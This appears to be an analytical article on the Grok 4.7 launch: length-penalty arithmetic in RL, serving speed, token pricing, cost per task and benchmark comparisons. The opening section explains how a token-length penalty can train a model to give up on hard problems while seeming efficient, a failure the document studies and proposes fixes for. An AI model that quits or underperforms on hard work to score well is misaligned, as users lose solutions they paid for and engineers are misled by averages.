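### How a length penalty teaches a model to quit

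A simple scoring rule is enough to produce the behaviour Musk described:

score = correct − λ × (thousands of tokens)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. SpaceXAI has not published its scoring rule, so the formula and the numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose a full attempt at a hard problem takes 40,000 tokens and succeeds 20% of the time, while a full attempt at an easy problem takes 5,000 tokens and succeeds 95% of the time. On either problem, the model can also quit after 1,000 tokens and guess, which succeeds 1% of the time. The table shows the average score for each choice.

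| λ | Hard: full attempt | Easy: full attempt | Either: quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | −11.80 | −0.55 | −0.29 |

At λ = 0.002, a full attempt scores better than quitting on both problems. At 0.01, a full attempt still scores better on the easy problem, but quitting scores better on the hard one. At 0.3, quitting scores better on both.

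The exact thresholds follow from setting the two choices equal. On the hard problem, a full attempt is better as long as

0.20 − 40λ > 0.01 − λ

which means λ must be below 0.19/39, or about 0.005. On the easy problem the condition is 0.95 − 5λ > 0.01 − λ, so λ must be below 0.94/4, or 0.235. In both cases the threshold is the extra chance of success divided by the extra thousands of tokens. A λ of 0.01 therefore means that every additional thousand tokens has to raise the chance of success by at least one percentage point. On the hard problem they raise it by only about half a point.

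The upper threshold is 48 times the lower one, and anywhere between them the model appears to work normally on easy problems. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, a model that quits the hard ones cuts its average from 22,500 tokens to 3,000, a saving of 87%, while its overall success rate falls from 57.5% to 48%. An engineer watching the averages might see a large gain in efficiency for a modest loss of accuracy, and would have to check the hard problems separately to see that the model had practically stopped solving them. This may be how such a fault could go unnoticed until close to the planned release.

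#### What happens during training

The training software does these calculations, not the model. In the common form of RL for language models, the software has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the scores. It then makes behaviour in above-average attempts more likely and behaviour in below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose the model makes eleven attempts at the hard problem with λ = 0.01. In ten it makes a full attempt, and two of these succeed and score 0.6 each, while eight fail and score −0.4 each. In the eleventh, it quits, guesses wrong and scores −0.01. The average is about −0.18, so quitting scores 0.17 above average despite the wrong answer. The two successes are also well above average, but the eight failures outweigh them, so full attempts become a little less likely overall.

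Quitting then reinforces itself. As the model makes fewer full attempts, it has fewer successes to learn from, so it is less likely to learn to solve the problem more often or with fewer tokens. With enough training, its success rate on a full attempt might have risen from 20% to 50%, which would have made the attempt worthwhile, but a model that has learned to quit makes too few full attempts to improve that much.

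Cursor has used similar arithmetic on purpose. *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL*, a September 2025 blog post, describes how the company trained a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. In its example, a suggestion scores 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and making no suggestion scores 0. A suggestion's average score is therefore its chance of acceptance minus 0.25, so the model learns to make no suggestion when that chance is below 25%. The updated model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Training a model to hold back in this way is useful if the scores match what users want.

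#### Where the penalty should be

One way to choose λ is to compare the price of tokens with the value of a solution. At Grok 4.7's launch price, a thousand output tokens cost 0.6 cents. The full attempt at the hard problem costs about 23 cents more than quitting and adds 19 percentage points to the chance of success, so it is worth making for any customer who values the solution at more than $1.23.

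A penalty of λ = 0.01 would be right only for someone who values a solved problem at 60 cents. For a company that would pay $50 to have a bug fixed, λ should be about 0.0001. This leaves out waiting time and the cost of the text the model reads, but those would have to be very large to justify a penalty of 0.01. For the programmers and businesses that SpaceXAI was selling to, giving up early on hard problems usually loses more value than it saves.

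Longer tasks lower the threshold further. If a task takes 400,000 tokens and the model succeeds half the time, a full attempt beats quitting only if λ is below 0.49/399, or about 0.0012. A penalty of 0.002 was safe for both problems in the table, but it would make the model abandon this one. SpaceXAI weighted Grok 4.7's RL towards tasks that take many hours, so a penalty that had worked well for Grok 4.6 could have become too large without anyone changing it. That is a guess, but it would explain why an experienced team made the mistake on this model and apparently not on the previous one.

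### What researchers have tried

Muzhi Dai, Shixuan Liu and Qingyi Si described almost the same failure in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025). They found that with a length penalty, a model's accuracy could collapse abruptly as its answers got shorter, often early in training. Their remedy applies the penalty only to problems where a high share of the model's attempts are correct, and scores the rest on correctness alone. On five tests of mathematics and science, this shortened the models' reasoning by 47% and raised average accuracy by about 1.5%.

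Violet Xiang and colleagues made the adjustment gradual in *Just Enough Thinking* (2025). They multiplied the penalty by the model's current success rate on the problem, so extra tokens are penalized more on easy problems than on hard ones. When they trained a small mathematics model (1.5 billion parameters) with this rule, its average token use fell by half without a significant loss of accuracy. It also did better on the hardest problems than models trained with a uniform penalty, because it used some of the saved tokens there.

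In the illustrative example, the rule would reduce λ on the hard problem from 0.01 to 0.002. A full attempt then scores 0.12 and quitting about 0.01, so the model keeps trying. The rule is also partly self-correcting, because if the model starts quitting, its success rate drops, and so does the penalty that encouraged it to quit.

Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette instead applied the penalty only to correct answers in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025). A wrong answer scores zero at any length, so the model gains nothing by making it shorter. They compared each correct answer's length with the lengths of other correct answers to the same problem, and capped the deduction so that a correct answer always scores more than a wrong one. The two open models they trained, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, used far fewer tokens and kept most of their accuracy.

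Arora and Zanette's cap is very important for many-hour tasks. Without it, if the plain penalty with λ = 0.01 applied only to correct answers, a correct solution of 400,000 tokens would score 1 − 4 = −3, and the model would learn to avoid solving the task.

The drawback of their approach is that if wrong answers score the same at any length, nothing discourages the model from writing 200,000 tokens on a problem it has no chance of solving, and customers pay for those tokens. Moonshot's compromise for Kimi k1.5 deducts points from long answers, right or wrong, and gives short answers a bonus only if they are correct. The deduction depends on length relative to other attempts at the same problem, so it doesn't grow with the size of the task. Moonshot also found that the penalty could slow early training, so it left the penalty off at first. That seems a sensible precaution for any model that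 still has to learn the hard tasks.

In *DLER* (2025), Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued instead that models lose accuracy mainly because of flaws in the RL procedure, and that elaborate penalties are unnecessary. For example, a model's attempts can become too similar, leaving the software little to compare. The team corrected these flaws and used the simplest penalty, giving zero to any answer over a fixed length. Their models' answers became more than 70% shorter and were more accurate than those from earlier methods. A version with tighter limits on easier questions saved more tokens, so their results also suggest that difficulty matters.

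If the Nvidia team is right, a lower λ might have fixed only part of SpaceXAI's problem. Models can also give up early for reasons unrelated to length penalties. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing difficulty. Beyond a certain point, the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of tokens left. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1, whose developers describe no length penalty in their published account of its training. Critics objected that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others required impractically long answers. This weakens the result, but it is still a reason to take the "might" in Musk's explanation seriously.

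All of this research used models hundreds of times smaller than Grok 4.7 or tasks much shorter than many hours of work, and most of it used mathematics problems with a single checkable answer. The incentive to quit should still apply to Grok 4.7, because it follows from the scoring rule, but the size of the savings may differ.

### What SpaceXAI may have changed before 21 September

SpaceXAI has not published what it did in the ten days between Musk's post and the release. The time was too short to pretrain a new base model of this size, so any fix must have come in the later stages of training or in the settings.

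The simplest repair would have been to lower λ and continue the RL run. This works if the model still sometimes makes a full attempt, because those attempts can earn high scores again. If it had almost stopped making them, the engineers could have gone back to a checkpoint (a copy of the parameters saved before the problem appeared) and repeated the last part of the run with a lighter penalty. They could also have switched to a rule that accounts for difficulty. Any of these repairs would have fit into ten days if the problem had started late in the run, though the team would also have had to repeat some testing.

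SpaceXAI says on the launch page that Grok 4.7 "works longer on difficult tasks", the opposite of the fault Musk had described. A weaker penalty would have this effect, but so would RL on many-hour tasks, and the company would probably have advertised it anyway. The released model's token use is better evidence of whether the penalty was weakened, since that should have made the model write more on hard tasks.

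SpaceXAI changed much more of its training system for the next model. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that the company rewrote its RL software in C and C++ and extensively revised the SFT data.

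## Serving speed, token use and the cost of a task

In his July post, Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would be slightly slower to serve than Grok 4.6 and would need fewer tokens. Two formulas connect those predictions to what a customer notices, the wait and the bill:

writing time = output tokens ÷ tokens per second

cost = new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price

Output is everything the model writes, including its reasoning, and input is everything it reads. The service charges less for cached input because it has already processed that text for an earlier request. Output tokens appear in both formulas, so a model that writes twice as much takes longer and costs more even at the same speed and prices.

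On the launch page, SpaceXAI described Grok 4.7 as "served at the same price and speed" as Grok 4.6. If so, any difference in how long a task takes or how much it costs must come from the number of tokens each model uses.

### What limits the speed

A model can read thousands of input tokens at once, but it has to write one token after another, because each depends on the one before. For every new token, the chips read the active parameters (the ones that token uses) from memory. With a single user, this reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, so it sets a ceiling:

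tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the chips can read in a second. Nvidia lists 8 terabytes a second for its B300 chip, so eight of them can read 64 terabytes a second. If Grok 4.7 has 78 billion active parameters, as Kimi K3's proportions would suggest, and SpaceXAI stores them at 4 bits each, the chips have to read about 39 gigabytes per token. Bandwidth would then limit the speed to about 1,600 tokens a second.

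Commercial services run far below that, mostly because of batching. The chips serve many users together, reading each parameter once and applying it to every user's token. Extra users therefore add almost no reading in a dense model, but they add a lot in a mixture of experts, because the model sends different tokens to different experts.

K3 again provides a convenient example, since it uses 16 of the 896 routed experts in a layer for each token, or one in 56. If the choices were random, the share of experts needed by at least one of B tokens would be

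1 − (55/56)^B

That is 44% for 32 tokens and 99% for 256. The table applies this to a 2.1-trillion-parameter model with K3's proportions, stored at 4 bits on eight B300s.

| Users served together | Data read per step | Ceiling for each user | Ceiling for all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 GB | 1,600 tokens/s | 1,600 tokens/s |
| 8 | 159 GB | 400 tokens/s | 3,200 tokens/s |
| 32 | 472 GB | 136 tokens/s | 4,300 tokens/s |
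| 256 | 1,040 GB | 62 tokens/s | 15,800 tokens/s |

Real speeds would be lower, because the chips also have to read the stored results of every conversation and exchange data with one another, but serving more users at once still trades speed for total output. Going from one user to 256 makes the service about 26 times slower for each user and produces almost ten times as many tokens from the same chips.

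With 256 users, the chips read almost the whole model at every step, so the total parameter count matters as much as the active count. If Grok 4.7 has the same proportions as Grok 4.6 and is 40% larger, it would be about 29% slower on the same chips at the same precision. If SpaceXAI enlarged it only by adding experts, it would run at the same speed for a single user but nearly 29% slower on a busy service.

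SpaceXAI could make up for this by spreading each copy of the model over 40% more chips, serving fewer users at a time, or using lower precision. Grok 4.7 is the larger model, but at 4 bits it would take up less memory than Grok 4.6 at 8 bits, so a busy service could run it faster.

It could also draft several tokens at once. A small, quick model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and then supplies one token of its own. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google, who described the method in 2022, gave a formula for the average number of tokens per pass:

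(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

Here k is the number of guesses and a is the chance that each one is accepted. With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, the large model produces about 3.4 tokens per run instead of one. Code should suit this method well, since much of it is repeated names and brackets.

In a mixture of experts, a lone user gains much less from drafting. Checking four guesses means processing five tokens, which together use more experts than one token does. With the proportions in the table, the chips would read 110 gigabytes per pass instead of 39, so generation would be only about 1.2 times as fast. In practice the gain is larger, because neighbouring tokens often share experts. A busy service reads nearly all the experts anyway, so it can gain more from drafting, at least until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

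A model's speed depends on its size and on how much hardware the company gives each user. Musk's warning was reasonable for a model 40% larger, but SpaceXAI could still keep the old speed by paying for more hardware or running the model more efficiently.

### What the speed measurements can detect

The testing company Artificial Analysis repeatedly times models through their APIs. It divides the number of output tokens by the full length of the request, including the initial wait. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6: Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* and another reading from the same page give these speeds for the older model:

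| Grok 4.6 at | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| low effort | 67 tokens/s | 87 tokens/s |
| medium | 75 tokens/s | 72 tokens/s |
| high | 69 tokens/s | 77 tokens/s |
| xhigh | 70 tokens/s | 78 tokens/s |

Reasoning effort has no consistent effect on speed, but it affects the wait for an answer by changing how much the model writes first. In the first set of readings, the first token of the answer arrived after 7 seconds at low effort and 25 seconds at xhigh.

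The measured speed of the same model at the same setting can differ by 30% between readings, as it did at low effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs Grok 4.6*, which dates from an older version of the firm's tests, lists only 55 tokens a second for Grok 4.6 at xhigh. The method may have changed since then, but the number of users and the hardware behind the API probably changed too.

A slight slowdown would be very hard to see in these numbers, since even the full 29% that the larger size could cause is within the range of the readings. A fair comparison needs many measurements of both models over the same days. Even then, the older model may run faster than it used to, because its chips are less busy once most customers have moved to the new one.

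The main evidence that the two models run at the same speed is therefore SpaceXAI's own statement. The statement is probably about right, because the company has the best data and could easily have repeated Musk's warning. It may also mean "roughly the same", in which case a model that was 5% slower would be consistent with both Musk's warning and the launch page.

SpaceXAI also sells a fast variant with twice the output speed at twice the price. *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing* (Franzen, 2026) noted on launch day that the company had given no figure in tokens per second and that nobody outside it had measured the variant. If the standard model writes about 70 tokens a second, as Grok 4.6 does, the fast one should write about 140. Customers can get the fast variant only in Cursor and Grok Build, not through the public API, according to Digital Matters' *Grok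 4.7: Same Price as Grok 4.6, Higher Cost per Task* (2026).

SpaceXAI doesn't explain on the launch page how the fast variant works. The obvious method is to serve fewer users at once. In the batching table, going from 256 users to 32 slightly more than doubles the speed for each user, but the chips' total output falls by almost three quarters. With that drop in output, SpaceXAI would need to charge more than double to earn the same from each chip, so it probably uses other methods as well or accepts a lower margin.

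### What SpaceXAI charges for tokens

Grok 4.7 has the same price list as Grok 4.6. In dollars per million tokens:

| Type of token | Prompt up to 200,000 tokens | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Cached input | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Output | $6.00 | $12.00 |

A US-only version of the service costs 10% more. Grok 4.7's token price is low for a leading American model. SpaceXAI's launch table lists $4 and $20 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and $10 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. In Franzen's list, the Chinese model Qwen3.8-Max costs the same as Grok 4.7, and several other Chinese models cost less.

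The higher rates apply to the whole request, including the output, when the prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. A request with 180,000 cached input tokens, 10,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 11.6 cents. With 20,000 more cached tokens, it costs 25.2 cents, more than twice as much for a prompt about a tenth longer. Digital Matters recommends splitting such requests into smaller ones or using compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. Both save money, though a summary can leave out a detail that is needed later.

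Cached input matters so much because a language model keeps no memory between requests. At every step, an agent's software has to resend the whole history: the instructions, the files the model has opened and the results of its commands. Most of that text is the same as in the previous step, so the service stores the intermediate results for it and charges a quarter of the normal input price.

Even at a quarter of the price, the cost of the history adds up quickly. If a job starts with 20,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the model processes 3.45 million input tokens over 50 steps and 6.23 million over 70. That is 81% more input for 40% more steps, because the extra steps come at the end, when the history is longest. In a long job, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

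Artificial Analysis (2026) found almost exactly this pattern in August when it compared two models on AA-Briefcase, its test of long office tasks. Grok 4.6 took about 53 turns per task, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took about 103. Opus 5 took nearly twice as many turns but used four times as much input, about 2 billion tokens compared with 0.5 billion.

The firm also noticed that SpaceXAI raised the price of cached input from 30 to 50 cents when it moved from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, while keeping the headline rates at $2 for new input and $6 for output. The cached input price is probably the most important one on the list for agents.

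### What testers measured per task

Artificial Analysis runs each model through a set of tests called the Intelligence Index and reports its average output tokens and cost per task. Most of the criticism of Grok 4.7 in its first days was based on these numbers.

Cross (2026), in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success*, reported that Grok 4.7 used about 81,000 output tokens per task at xhigh effort, compared with 36,000 for Grok 4.6 at high effort and 27,000 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting. Part of the 2.25-fold increase from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 comes from the higher effort setting, so the increase alone does not show that Musk's promise failed completely.

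The cost comparison is better because Digital Matters also reports costs at equal effort. At high effort, the default for both models, Grok 4.7 cost about 47% more per task than Grok 4.6. At xhigh, it cost about twice as much per task as Grok 4.6 did at high.

The index has changed repeatedly, so older figures are misleading. Grok 4.6's cost of $0.84 per task in August is not directly comparable to Grok 4.7's $3.74 in September, because the firm had introduced a newer version of the index by then. Digital Matters gives Grok 4.6's cost on that version as $1.86.

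| Model and effort | Version of the index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, low | August (4.1) | $0.25 |
| Grok 4.6, high | August (4.1) | $0.84 |
| Grok 4.6, high | September (4.3) | $1.86 |
| Grok 4.7, high | September (4.3) | about $2.73 |
| Grok 4.7, xhigh | September (4.3) | $3.74 |
| Grok 4.6, xhigh | later (5.0) | $4.68 |

Only the three September rows can be compared with each other. In those rows, switching to Grok 4.7 adds $0.87 per task and raising the effort to xhigh adds another dollar, so the effort setting accounts for a little over half of the widely reported doubling. Comparing the August figure with the September one would make the cost appear to have risen by a factor of 4.5, and comparing the last two rows would make Grok 4.7 appear to be the cheaper model.

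The setting can also affect cost more than the choice of model does. In August, Grok 4.6 cost 3.4 times as much on the high setting as on the low one, while the difference between the two models on high was 47%.

### One task's bill

Output tokens explain only about 14% of the $1.88 rise in cost per task, assuming that the firm averages tokens and dollars in the same way. At $6 per million, 36,000 output tokens cost 22 cents and 81,000 cost 49 cents, a difference of 27 cents. Nearly all the rest of the rise must come from input. Most coverage blamed output tokens for the higher cost, and Digital Matters did so in a subheading.

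The bill below breaks down the two measured totals. The totals and the output tokens come from the index. The split between new and cached input assumes that 90% of the input came from the cache and that no prompt exceeded 200,000 tokens.

| Item | Grok 4.6, high | Grok 4.7, xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| New input at $2 | 253,000 tokens: $0.51 | 501,000 tokens: $1.00 |
| Cached input at $0.50 | 2,276,000 tokens: $1.14 | 4,506,000 tokens: $2.25 |
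| Output at $6 | 36,000 tokens: $0.22 | 81,000 tokens: $0.49 |
| Total | $1.86 | $3.74 |

A different cache share would move money between the first two rows without changing their sum. The result also looks realistic. In this bill, Grok 4.6 reads about 70 tokens for each one it writes, and Grok 4.7 reads about 62. When Artificial Analysis ran Grok 4.6 at xhigh on the later version of the index, the model read 4.55 billion tokens and wrote 79.9 million, a ratio of 57.

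Cached input is the largest item on both bills, although it has the lowest price per token. At Grok 4.5's old cached-input rate of 30 cents, the Grok 4.6 task would have cost $1.40 and the Grok 4.7 task $2.84.

The same reasoning applies at equal effort. If output accounted for all of the extra $0.87 at high effort, Grok 4.7 would have generated about 146,000 more tokens per task than Grok 4.6, but it generated only 81,000 in total at xhigh. So most of the extra cost must have come from input, presumably because the new model took more steps or put longer files and results into its history. Less of its input may also have come from the cache, which would raise the cost without adding tokens. But SpaceXAI advertises that the model works longer and checks its work more carefully, both of which mean more steps.

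Longer attempts would also be consistent with a weaker length penalty after the delay, but cost alone isn't enough to distinguish that from the effect of training on many-hour tasks.

Output tokens affect how long a task takes much more than what it costs. The firm's figures for Grok 4.6 at xhigh follow the first formula closely. One reading was 13.9 minutes per task at 70 tokens a second and the other was 12.5 minutes at 78, both of which work out to about 58,000 tokens per task. The next table applies the formula to the September figures. It assumes 70 tokens a second for both standard models, as SpaceXAI's statement implies, and 140 for the fast variant.

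| Model and effort | Output tokens | Writing time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, high | 36,000 | 8.6 minutes | $1.86 |
| Grok 4.7, xhigh | 81,000 | 19.3 minutes | $3.74 |
| Grok 4.7 fast, xhigh | 81,000 | 9.6 minutes | $7.48 |

A customer who moves from the first row to the third waits slightly longer and pays four times as much. These times exclude running tests and other tools, which can take longer than the writing. If Grok 4.7 were 10% slower than SpaceXAI says, the time in the middle row would rise to 21.4 minutes. The extra tokens have a much larger effect, so speed, which Musk warned about, matters less than token use.

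SpaceXAI advertises Grok 4.7 as "twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models", but this refers to speed and price per token. At its top setting, GPT-6 Astra writes a third as many tokens per task as Grok 4.7, so Grok 4.7 would take longer to finish writing even if it wrote each token twice as fast.

### SpaceXAI's own charts

The launch page has a chart that plots each model's score on the coding test CursorBench 4.0 against its average cost per task, and readers can switch from cost to tokens or steps. SpaceXAI says the chart puts Grok 4.7 "at the frontier in price-performance", meaning that no other model in the comparison scores higher for the same money or less.

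That is plausible, but it is a different claim from Musk's. The chart compares Grok 4.7 with GPT-5.6 Sol and three Anthropic models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). SpaceXAI left out Grok 4.6, so the chart can't show whether the new model is more economical than the old one. A low cost is also weak evidence of token efficiency when the price per token is so low. Grok 4.7's output price is $6, against $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can write more than three times as much and still cost less.

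The chart uses CursorBench, which covers long coding jobs, while the Intelligence Index includes knowledge questions and other work that many of SpaceXAI's customers don't need. A company that uses Grok only for programming could reasonably give the chart more weight than the index when choosing between suppliers. To decide whether to upgrade from Grok 4.6, it would have to run both models on its own projects.

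### Token efficiency at equal quality

A model that costs more per task may still be more token-efficient if it does better work. One way to account for quality is to divide the cost per task by the share of tasks the model solves. At high effort, Grok 4.7 would have to solve 47% more tasks than Grok 4.6 for the two to cost the same per solved task.

SpaceXAI's launch table compares both models at high effort only on DeepSWE, where Grok 4.7 solved 9% more tasks than Grok 4.6. If costs on DeepSWE rose as much as on the index, each solved task became about 35% more expensive. At xhigh, Grok 4.7 has to solve twice as many tasks as Grok 4.6 at high to match its cost per solved task. It comes close only on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long command-line jobs, where it solved 1.87 times as many. On CursorBench, it solved only 1.15 times as many.

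Cross makes a similar calculation for Harvey's legal test. Grok 4.7 has a success rate of 19.6%, so a team would need about five runs per success, at 81,000 output tokens each, or about 410,000 tokens in total. Grok 4.6 would need more than six runs, but at 36,000 tokens each, it would use about 230,000. The method is rough because the token counts come from a different set of tests. It also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success, but a model that fails a task once often fails it every time, and someone still has to notice the failure.

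For that reason, cost per success can undervalue the better model. Rerunning Grok 4.6 at half the price doesn't help with a task it can't do. On DeepSWE, the better model costs $0.87 more per task and its success rate is 5.8 percentage points higher, which comes to about $15 for each additional solved task. That is worth paying for a company that values a bug fix at $50. A company that uses the model for routine edits, which Grok 4.6 already handles, would mostly pay more for the same result.

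Grok 4.7 did not deliver the promised "even better token efficiency" at the default setting, where it costs substantially more than Grok 4.6 and its results improve too little to make up for it. The shortfall is clearer at xhigh, the setting SpaceXAI used for most of the scores it advertised. Musk could still be right about the lower settings. Grok 4.7 at medium effort might match Grok 4.6 at high for less money, since a larger model sometimes needs less reasoning to reach the same answer. The costs at high and xhigh don't rule that out, so a customer happy with Grok 4.6 should try medium first.

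## Whether Grok 4.7 was better than Grok 4.6 and its rivals

Grok 4.7's higher cost per task is worth paying only if the model does better work. SpaceXAI reported that it scored higher than Grok 4.6 on every test in the launch table. Artificial Analysis measured a small improvement and found Grok 4.7 much further behind the leading models than the launch table showed.

### SpaceXAI's launch table

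SpaceXAI compared four models on seven tests. The AA-Briefcase scores are Elo ratings and the others are percentages.

| Test | Kind of work | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | long coding jobs | 46.3 | 40.4 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | software engineering | 71.0 | 65.2 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| EEBench | electrical engineering | 64.0 | 53.0 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
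| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | office projects | 1,657 | 1,546 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | command-line jobs | 38.0 | 20.3 | 37.3 | 57.9 |
| Harvey | legal work | 19.6 | 15.8 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | clinical reasoning | 56.7 | 48.5 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

Grok 4.7 beat Grok 4.6 on all seven tests. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on five and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on three.

Artificial Analysis runs several of these tests itself and has published how they work. AA-Briefcase consists of 91 tasks from four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks. The model being tested gets emails, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and other files, and has up to 500 turns to produce the finished documents without internet access. AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then grade the documents, partly against a checklist and partly by comparing two models' work on the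 same task. If these judges favour models from their own families, Grok is at a disadvantage, because none of them is a Grok model.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model does by typing commands, and automatic tests check whether the result works. In HealthBench Professional, the model writes the next reply in each of 525 conversations. Another model scores the reply against a checklist, and the score is adjusted for length.

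Some of the margins in the table are too small to show which model is better. Grok 4.7's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench is 0.7 percentage points, which is less than half of one task out of 66. With so few tasks, luck can easily move a score by six points. The one-point lead over Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE is hardly better evidence, because SpaceXAI's DeepSWE figure for Grok 4.6 changed from 65.9% in August to 65.2% in September. If both leads are counted as ties, Grok 4.7 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on four tests and Fable 5.1 on two (EEBench and Harvey's legal test).

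Grok 4.7 scored almost 18 points higher than Grok 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. This is the biggest gain in the table and too large to be due to luck. Franzen also singled out this test in his launch-day report.

Scores on Harvey's test exaggerate differences between models. In its August table, SpaceXAI credited the legal scores to Vals, an independent testing company. The figures for Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol are the same in both tables. In Artificial Analysis's own version of the test, a document that fails one criterion fails completely. The low scores suggest that Vals grades the same way.

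Suppose each document had 30 criteria, and a model met each one independently with the same probability. A model that met 94.7% of the criteria would pass 19.6% of the documents, as Grok 4.7 did. One that met 88.4% would pass only 2.5%, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The number 30 is made up, but a modest advantage on each criterion can produce an eightfold lead in this way. By the same arithmetic, Grok 4.6 would have met 94.0%, so the improvement from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 could be less than one percentage point per criterion. The all-or-nothing score may still be more useful to a law firm that needs a document with no mistakes.

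### Elo ratings and the missing 148 points

Elo ratings come from chess. They turn the results of many pairwise comparisons into one number per player, or here per model. If model A's rating is D points higher than model B's, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

SpaceXAI's launch page also has a chart for GDPval, a set of tasks from jobs such as lawyer, nurse and financial analyst. Fable 5.1 has 1,735 points, Grok 4.7 has 1,695, Grok 4.6 has 1,605 and GPT-6 Astra has 1,542. By these scores, a judge should prefer Grok 4.7's work to Grok 4.6's about 63% of the time, to GPT-6 Astra's about 71% of the time and to Fable 5.1's about 44% of the time.

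On AA-Briefcase, the 111-point gain over Grok 4.6 corresponds to a win rate of about 65%. This conversion is rougher because Artificial Analysis combines the checklist results with the pairwise ones and has modified the formula.

In August, though, Grok 4.6 had a GDPval-AA rating of 1,753. Comparing that figure with September's 1,695 would make Grok 4.7 look worse than the model it replaced.

The scale had changed in between. Only differences between Elo ratings matter, since adding 200 points to every model's rating would leave the predicted win rates the same. The tester therefore has to fix the scale by giving one model a set rating, which is called anchoring. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored both GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase and changed how it samples the comparisons. SpaceXAI's chart is labelled only "GDPval", but it almost certainly uses the re-anchored ratings.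 The ratings of OpenAI's models support this, since GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,728 points in August and its stronger successor had 1,542 in September.

The new anchoring can't fully explain the change, because it moves every model's score by the same amount. Grok 4.6 was 12 points ahead of Fable 5 in August but 130 points behind Fable 5.1 in September. On AA-Briefcase, it went from 3 points ahead to 132 behind. The new sampling may account for some of this, but a shift of similar size on two different tests suggests that Fable 5.1 was a substantial improvement on Fable 5. SpaceXAI had caught up with Fable in August, then fell behind within about three weeks. Grok 4.7 later recovered most of that loss on these two tests.

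Percentages are also hard to compare across versions of a test. Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 26% on version 3.0 and 20.3% on version 4.0. It scored 69.9% on CursorBench 3.2 and 40.4% on CursorBench 4.0.

### How fair the comparison was

Some of the gain could have come from the effort setting, since SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.6 at high but ran Grok 4.7 at xhigh on every test except DeepSWE.

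Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4.6 at xhigh effort, and it scored 1,538 on AA-Briefcase v1.1 and 17.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Both scores are slightly lower than the high-effort scores in SpaceXAI's table. The differences are small and the two companies may have used different harnesses, but there is no sign that extra effort helped Grok 4.6. Grok 4.7's gains on both tests are therefore probably real.

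The GDPval results are less clear. Artificial Analysis rates Grok 4.6 at 1,661 at xhigh effort, 56 points above the high-effort figure in SpaceXAI's chart. The 1,661 comes from a later version of the test, anchored to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600, so the two figures may not be comparable. If they were on the same scale, the effort setting would explain more than half of Grok 4.7's 90-point gain.

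On DeepSWE, both models ran at high effort and Grok 4.7 scored 5.8 points higher. SpaceXAI didn't explain why it ran this test at high rather than xhigh, but Grok 4.7 may have scored no better at xhigh. SpaceXAI published no scores at equal effort for the other four tests.

The rivals ran at their maximum settings, so effort is not a reason to discount Grok 4.7's results against them.

#### CursorBench and its owner

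SpaceX's ownership of Cursor raises two concerns about CursorBench. The Cursor data in Grok's training may resemble the test closely enough to give Grok an advantage, even if no test question leaked. SpaceX can also decide what the next version of the test emphasizes.

The results give little support to the second worry. Fable 5.1 won CursorBench 4.0 by 5.5 points. Grok 4.6 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.7 points on version 3.2 of the benchmark but trailed it by 1.3 points on the newer version 4.0.

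The first worry is harder to dismiss. Grok 4.7 was 4.6 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on CursorBench but 1.7 points behind it on DeepSWE, another software engineering benchmark. Training on Cursor's data could explain this pattern, but so could the effort setting, since Grok 4.7 ran at xhigh on CursorBench and at high on DeepSWE.

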